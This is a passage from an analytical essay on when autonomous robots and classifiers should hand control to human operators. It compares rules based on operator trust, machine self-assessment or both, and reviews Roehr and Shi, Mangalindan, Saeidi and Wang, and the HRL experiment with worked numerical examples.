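Roehr and Shi (2010), in *Using a self-confidence measure for a system-initiated switch between autonomy modes*, proposed such a rule for a small team of robots meant to explore the Moon under the supervision of operators on the ground. Trust and machine self-confidence both run from 0 to 1, and the robot acts autonomously as long as

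self-confidence > 1 − trust

Trust stays fixed during a task, while self-confidence changes as the robot works. Suppose self-confidence drops to 0.3:

| Trust | Self-confidence needed | What the robot does at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 1, which is impossible | The operator is always in control |
| 0.5 | More than 0.5 | Hands over |
| 0.8 | More than 0.2 | Continues |
| 1 | More than 0 | Continues |

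At full trust the check nearly vanishes, because the robot hands over only if its self-confidence reaches zero.

The rule counts the robot's record twice. Roehr and Shi define self-confidence as the robot's estimate of its chance of success given all current information, including its past experience, so the record is already part of the estimate. If it were not, a good record would be a reason to doubt a single low reading, because most alarms from a robot that rarely fails are false.

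For example, suppose a robot has succeeded in 80% of past runs and now detects a kind of wheel slip that is nine times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. By Bayes' rule, its odds of success fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.3, which takes the good record into account. But with trust at 0.8, the robot continues. In the earlier search mission, where a failure costs 100, a handoff costs 6 and the operator completes 70% of legs, the expected cost would be about 70 for continuing and 36 for a handoff.

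The rule also leaves out how well the operator would do. Roehr and Shi assume a well-trained operator, but even a well-trained operator may be worse than the robot at some tasks.

In this rule, "trust" means the robot's past success rate at the task, at a given level of autonomy, blended with a starting value until the robot has enough experience. If the starting value is 0.5 and the robot needs 100 runs, then after 40 runs with 36 successes its trust is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. The operator's attitude toward the robot doesn't affect this number. The rule therefore combines the robot's reliability with its estimate for the present situation, and we can infer little from it about what would happen if real operator trust replaced the success rate.

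Roehr and Shi tested the idea only in simulation. Random events lowered the simulated robot's self-confidence, and a simulated operator then spent about a minute helping, with a 10% chance that the help would fail. The robot could move to a higher level of autonomy after 100 runs if at least 80% of them succeeded. Even a robot that succeeded in all 100 runs, and therefore had a trust of 1, could plausibly have a true failure rate of about 3%, with almost no check left to catch those failures.

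### When trust and self-confidence disagree

The three approaches differ mainly when one signal is high and the other is low. In the table, "high" means 0.8 and "low" means 0.3. A robot that relies on self-assessment alone hands over control when its self-assessment is below 0.64, the threshold for the search mission.

| Operator's trust | Robot's self-confidence | Self-assessment decides | Self-assessment informs the operator | Roehr and Shi's rule |
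|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Robot drives | Operator probably lets the robot drive | Robot drives |
| High | Low | Robot hands over | Operator has a reason to take over but may dismiss it | Robot drives |
| Low | High | Robot drives | Operator may take over anyway | Robot drives |
| Low | Low | Robot hands over | Operator probably takes over | Robot hands over |

When the robot's self-assessed competence and the operator's trust are both high, the main danger is that the robot will fail without signalling it while the operator is looking at something else. When both are low, the operator should usually take over, but if the ground would be hard for anyone to cross, cancelling the trip may be better.

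The operator's trust can be high while the robot's self-confidence is low, as when the search robot has spent the morning on open ground and then reaches rubble. The operator's trust is well founded but based on a different kind of terrain. If the self-assessment is accurate, a robot that hands over control on its own authority does best in this case. If the robot can only report its self-assessment, the result depends on whether the operator believes the report.

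The opposite case, in which the operator distrusts a confident robot, is more ambiguous. The robot may have failed on rubble an hour ago, which is a poor reason to take over on open ground, or the operator may have heard that the floor ahead is about to give way. A rule based only on a trust score, such as 0.3, would treat both cases the same.

Under Roehr and Shi's rule, the robot drives in both cases where the signals disagree, because a high value for one makes up for a low value for the other. A more cautious rule could require both signals to be high, and the robot would then drive in only one of the four cases. Both rules "combine trust and self-assessment", so very little about a system's behavior can be predicted from that description alone.

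### The case for leaving trust out

Operator trust is often out of date. In Mangalindan and Srivastava's (2024) *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, eleven students supervised a simulated robot that collected items from grocery shelves, and rated their trust on an 11-point scale after each item. In the model fitted to these ratings, each new level of trust is 0.92 times the previous one plus an adjustment for what has just happened.

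If trust is at 7.4, about the average after a success, a failure on a hard item lowers it to 0.92 × 7.4 − 0.43, or about 6.4. If the robot's performance changes permanently, trust takes more than eight items to move halfway to its new level. That may be reasonable for a robot that will collect hundreds of items from the same shelves, but a search robot can get stuck on rubble before its operator has seen it attempt any task eight times.

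Trust can also fail to recover. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) used the same kind of task in *When To Seek Help*. They treated trust as a hidden state, either high or low, and inferred it from when 33 people let the robot work and when they interrupted it. The robot succeeded with 97% of easy items and 75% of hard ones, where an obstacle blocked the direct path.

| What the robot did | If trust was high: chance that it fell | If trust was low: chance that it rose |
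|---|---|---|
| Succeeded with an easy item | 0% | 0% |
| Failed with an easy item | 71% | 0% |
| Succeeded with a hard item | 0% | 64% |
| Failed with a hard item | 33% | 12% |

Taken literally, the estimates imply that an operator who lost trust when the robot dropped an easy item would not regain it through any number of easy successes. But the estimates for low trust are rough because low trust was uncommon in the data. The 64% estimate, for instance, has a standard error of 27 percentage points.

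It is reasonable to discount successes on easy items, since they are weak evidence of how the robot will do on hard ones. Even when participants' trust was low, they let the robot try 97% of easy items, compared with 43% of hard ones. Their decisions were more specific to the situation than their trust was, which is an argument against using a single trust value in a formula meant for every situation.

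Two people watching the same robot may also come to trust it differently. In a study of 51 supervisors, *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) classified 59.2% as "ambivalent" in how their trust responded to performance, 32.6% as "pessimistic" and 8.2% as "optimistic". *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that people's general tendency to trust automation still helped predict their trust after 40 trials, even after accounting for the automation's reliability. If trust determined the handoff threshold, the same robot on the same rubble would hand over to one operator and not another for reasons unrelated to how well either drives.

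Some of that tendency comes from experience with other machines. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways for autonomous systems to earn appropriate trust, describes an experiment in which pilots, who had long experience with automated systems, used more automation than students. But both groups reacted similarly when its reliability changed. The survey concludes that designers should aim to influence people's behaviour towards the machine rather than their trust in it, because a change in trust may not change what people do.

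Self-assessment is not necessarily more current than operator trust. An estimate made before the mission can become outdated when debris falls. The argument therefore supports replacing trust only with a self-assessment that the robot updates as it drives.

### The case for keeping the operator's judgement

A robot can misjudge its own competence for the same reason that it misjudges its task. Israelsen and Ahmed developed their scores for likely outcomes and planning quality on the assumption that the robot understood the user perfectly and had perfect models of the task. Using one neural network to assess another avoids this assumption but requires others. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, acknowledge that no known method guarantees an accurate self-assessment, especially for complex systems in new situations.

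An operator can sometimes catch problems that the robot's self-assessment misses. Roehr and Shi want human-initiated handoffs to be rare because they "indicate problems the robot could not even identify". That is a good reason to design robots that need few such handoffs, but it is also a reason to let operators keep initiating them.

The usual reply is that the operator's knowledge should enter the system as evidence about the situation, not as trust. An invented mission of 100 legs shows why this matters. Sixty legs cross ordinary open ground, 20 cross rubble, and 20 cross a floor that looks sound but is too weak for the robot. A structural engineer has told the operator about the floor. The robot completes 95% of the ordinary legs and 40% of the others, but it forecasts 95% success on the weak floor because it cannot detect the weakness. The operator completes 70% of the legs on any surface.

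| How control is allocated | Ordinary ground (60) | Rubble (20) | Weak floor (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drives throughout | 57 | 8 | 8 | 73 |
| Trusting operator takes over only on the weak floor | 57 | 8 | 14 | 79 |
| Robot hands over when its forecast is below 0.64 | 57 | 14 | 8 | 79 |
| Same rule, after the operator marks the weak floor on the map | 57 | 14 | 14 | 85 |
| Roehr and Shi's rule, with trust equal to the robot's average success rate | 57 | 8 | 8 | 73 |

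In the last row, trust is 0.73, so the robot keeps control whenever its self-confidence is above 0.27. Its forecast of 0.40 on rubble is well above that threshold, so the self-assessment makes no difference. Roehr and Shi's full definition uses the success rate under similar conditions, so it would do better if the surface of each leg were known in advance. Trust on rubble would then be 0.40, the threshold would rise to 0.60, and the robot would hand over control.

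If the operator could only lower the trust value and could not mark the map, they would have no way to tell the robot where the weak floor is. At a trust of 0.3, the robot would hand over on rubble but still drive onto the weak floor, because it forecasts 0.95 there. To keep it off the floor, the operator would have to lower trust to 0.05, and the robot would then hand over on ordinary ground too. The operator would drive all 100 legs and complete 70 of them, fewer than the robot would have completed alone.

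Some systems already treat the operator as a source of information. Roehr and Shi describe a method by Kaupp and Makarenko in which a robot estimates how much an answer from a person or any other source would improve its next decision, and asks only when the benefit is large enough. Waymo staff similarly use a blackout marker to tell the cars what has happened in a region, without changing how much they trust the cars elsewhere.

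The reply has limits. The robot's software may have nowhere to put the information. For example, a map may let the operator mark obstacles but not weak floors. If the operator marks a weak floor as an obstacle, the robot will avoid it, even though a lighter robot could cross it, or this one could at a lower speed. An operator may also notice that something is wrong without being able to say what, perhaps because the motors sound different. Marking a map also takes time, so if the robot is two metres from the weak floor, the operator should stop it before marking the map.

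The operator may also know something about the robot itself, for example that it has been overconfident since last night's software update, completing only 12 of the 20 legs for which it forecast a 90% chance of success. This is evidence about calibration, though it looks like a loss of trust. The right response is to treat a forecast of 0.90 under the new software as about 0.60 until there are more results. That estimate would trigger a handoff on ordinary ground in this mission, where the threshold is 0.64, but not when the only available operator completes half of the legs.

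So the reply is a good argument against adding trust to the formula for allocating control, but it gives little reason to remove the operator's stop button. The operator can press it without explaining why, and the robot does not need to turn that decision into a trust score to obey it.

When either the robot or the operator can end autonomous driving, unnecessary handoffs from both add up. If the operator in the fourth row also took over 24 of the ordinary legs out of general unease, the total would drop to 79, no better than letting the robot decide alone.

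### Comparing the robot with the operator

*Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems* (Saeidi and Wang, 2015) uses similar terms to Roehr and Shi but makes a different comparison. Its "self-confidence" is the human's, as in Lee's pasteurization plant, rather than the robot's. A computer estimates the human's trust in the robot and confidence in manual control, using measures the paper describes as objective and unbiased, and allocates control between the human and the robot.

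This comparison has an important advantage over Roehr and Shi's rule because it considers both possible drivers. If the computed trust tracks the robot's chance of success and the computed self-confidence tracks the operator's, the comparison resembles the cost rule for handoffs, except that it leaves out the cost of the handoff. It also reflects how people make the decision. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, by Williams, Yuh and Jain, similarly treats reliance as depending on both trust in the system and confidence in oneself.

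But Saeidi and Wang wanted their scheme to perform better than people do, and they also designed experiments to show that it could capture how people allocate control. These aims can conflict, because a scheme that copied people exactly would copy their mistakes. They therefore added an algorithm that gradually moves the operator towards a better pattern, and showed in simulations that it was effective. The need for this correction suggests that human patterns of trust are a useful starting point for an allocation rule, but that how closely a rule matches them is a poor measure of its quality.

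Wang made the distinction clearer in a later talk, *Trust-Based Control and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems* (2017), which separates "subjective trust" from "objective trust/trustworthiness". The talk's decision aids use objective trust, because improper trust can give the robot too much or too little autonomy. An objective measure of trustworthiness is close to an outside assessment of the robot's competence, so a system that uses it to allocate control has already replaced much of what an operator would mean by trust.

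### The HRL experiment

Warmsley and colleagues at HRL Laboratories tested a system that combines self-assessment with signals about the operator. The system labelled images instead of driving, but it faced the same problem of when to ask a person to take over.

Sixteen engineers and scientists from the company took part, eight in each of two rounds. Each worked through 50 images with each of two classifiers, both 80% accurate. For each image, the classifier indicated whether it needed help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to supply the label. Participants scored nothing if they took over when the classifier was right or let it submit a wrong label.

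One classifier's self-assessment was the probability of its chosen label, as in Ingram and colleagues' displays. The other's came from a separate network that Warmsley and colleagues had trained to predict whether the label was correct.

In the first round, a classifier triggered a request for help when its confidence was below a threshold, initially 50%. The threshold fell by five points if the participant ignored a request, making later requests less likely, and rose by five points if the participant took over without a request.

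| Average result in round one | Label probability | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that the participant let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Better self-assessment halved over-reliance and more than halved unnecessary takeovers. The gain in accuracy largely reflects the drop in over-reliance, because 4.75 uncorrected errors in 50 images leave about 90% right and 2.37 leave about 95%. Participants also reported about 34% more trust in the classifier with better self-assessment, even though the two classifiers were equally accurate.

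In the second round, one neural network predicted the participant's trust. Another used that prediction and the classifier's confidence to predict whether the participant would help, which determined when the classifier asked for help. The better self-assessment again reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance and improved team performance, and trust rose by about 52%.

These results are good evidence that the quality of the self-assessment matters when it triggers requests for help. They don't show whether trust belongs in the rule, because both classifiers in each round used the same rule. Comparing the rounds doesn't settle this either, because different people took part in each and Warmsley and colleagues did not test the two rules against each other. The participants were also familiar with AI, and the images were clear pictures of things like cats and ships, which a person can label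 easily, while a robot's operator often has a much harder job.

The threshold in the first round can also reduce warnings for the people who most need them. If a participant trusts the classifier too much and ignores four requests in a row, the threshold falls from 50% to 30%, and the classifier then submits a label with 35% confidence without asking for help. Lowering the threshold would be sensible if the four requests were false alarms, but the rule lowers it in both cases. It would be safer to lower it only when the classifier turns out to have been right, which the system could check after each image.

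A rule that predicts whether a person will help can have the same problem. Predicting that someone will not respond helps the robot avoid wasted requests, but an unresponsive operator does not make the robot more competent. If help is unlikely and the robot's chance of success is low, it should look for a safe way to stop or call someone else. Basich and colleagues' competence-aware robots have a related problem because the autonomy they learn to use depends on what the human believes about them.

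### How close anyone has come to a direct comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared trust alone, self-assessment alone and a combination of both with the same robot and the same operators. *When To Seek Help* comes closest. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated how trust changes, then compared a robot that used those estimates with one that ignored trust.

The team earned 3 points when the robot collected an item alone, 1 point when it asked for help, and none when the operator interrupted it, and lost 4 points when the robot failed. The robot has a 75% chance of collecting a hard item alone, so if the operator does not interrupt, trying is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Asking is always worth 1 point. The robot should therefore try alone only if the chance that the operator will let it is above 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%.

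That chance was 94% when trust was high and 43% when it was low. The two options are equally good when the probability of high trust is about 73%, which matches the threshold that Mangalindan and colleagues' planner computed. The average chance across all participants in the first experiment was about 82%, just above the break-even chance of about 80%, so the robot that ignored trust never asked for help.

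This rule uses trust only to help predict whether the operator will interrupt, and so whether the attempt will go ahead. The chance of success with a hard item stays at 75% throughout, regardless of trust. This use of trust is more defensible than letting it make up for low self-confidence.

Eighteen people worked with both robots, collecting 20 easy and 20 hard items with each. The median score was 84 with the robot that took trust into account and 69 with the one that did not, a statistically significant difference. Average trust afterwards was also higher for the first robot, at 50.7 compared with 44.9.

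Some of that gap may be luck. If operators could not foresee which attempts would fail, even a robot that nobody interrupted would average only about 81 points, and each failure scores 7 points less than a success. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of tracking trust, because one robot sometimes asked for help with hard items and the other never did. A third robot that asked for help equally often but at random would have been a useful addition.

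More importantly, neither robot assessed its chances with a particular item. Both had only the success rates that the experimenters had set for easy and hard items. A robot that could predict exactly which hard attempts would fail, and asked for help only with those, would average 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5 points per hard item if nobody interrupted it. That is twice the average from trying every time. Over 20 hard items, the gain would be 25 points, more than the 15 that separated the two robots. Real self-assessments are far from perfect, but this suggests that the experiment left a potentially large benefit of self-assessment untested.

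Mangalindan and Srivastava ran a smaller comparison in which five people also had to keep a cursor on a moving ball. This time the robot estimated the person's trust and how absorbed they were in the other task. The median score was 65.75 with this robot and 57 with one that never asked for help, and people interrupted it 16 times, compared with 23 for the other robot. With so few participants, these differences are only suggestive.

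The robot's policy in that study is also questionable outside the laboratory. With hard items, it was more willing to go ahead alone when the person was doing well at the cursor task, because a busy person interrupts less. This makes sense if interruptions are mostly a nuisance, but if operators interrupt because they see that something is about to go wrong, the robot has reason to be more cautious when they are busy.

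*Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024) tested another use of trust, in which the person's trust in a mobile robot and the robot's trust in the person adjust how much each contributes to the driving. Workload was 14.3% lower than when control switched entirely from one to the other. Blending the commands could have produced much of that reduction by itself, so the result does not show what trust contributed.

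A direct test would need at least four versions of the same system: the operator decides without reports, the operator decides with reports, the robot decides from its self-assessment, and a rule uses both signals. It would also need hazards that only the robot can detect and hazards that only the operator knows about, since the mix of hazards could determine which version performs best. In the invented mission, trust and self-assessment tie at 79 completed legs only because there is as much weak floor as rubble. With 30 legs of rubble and 10 of weak floor, the robot deciding for itself would complete 82 legs and the trusting operator 76. With 10 legs of rubble and 30 of weak floor, the result would be reversed.
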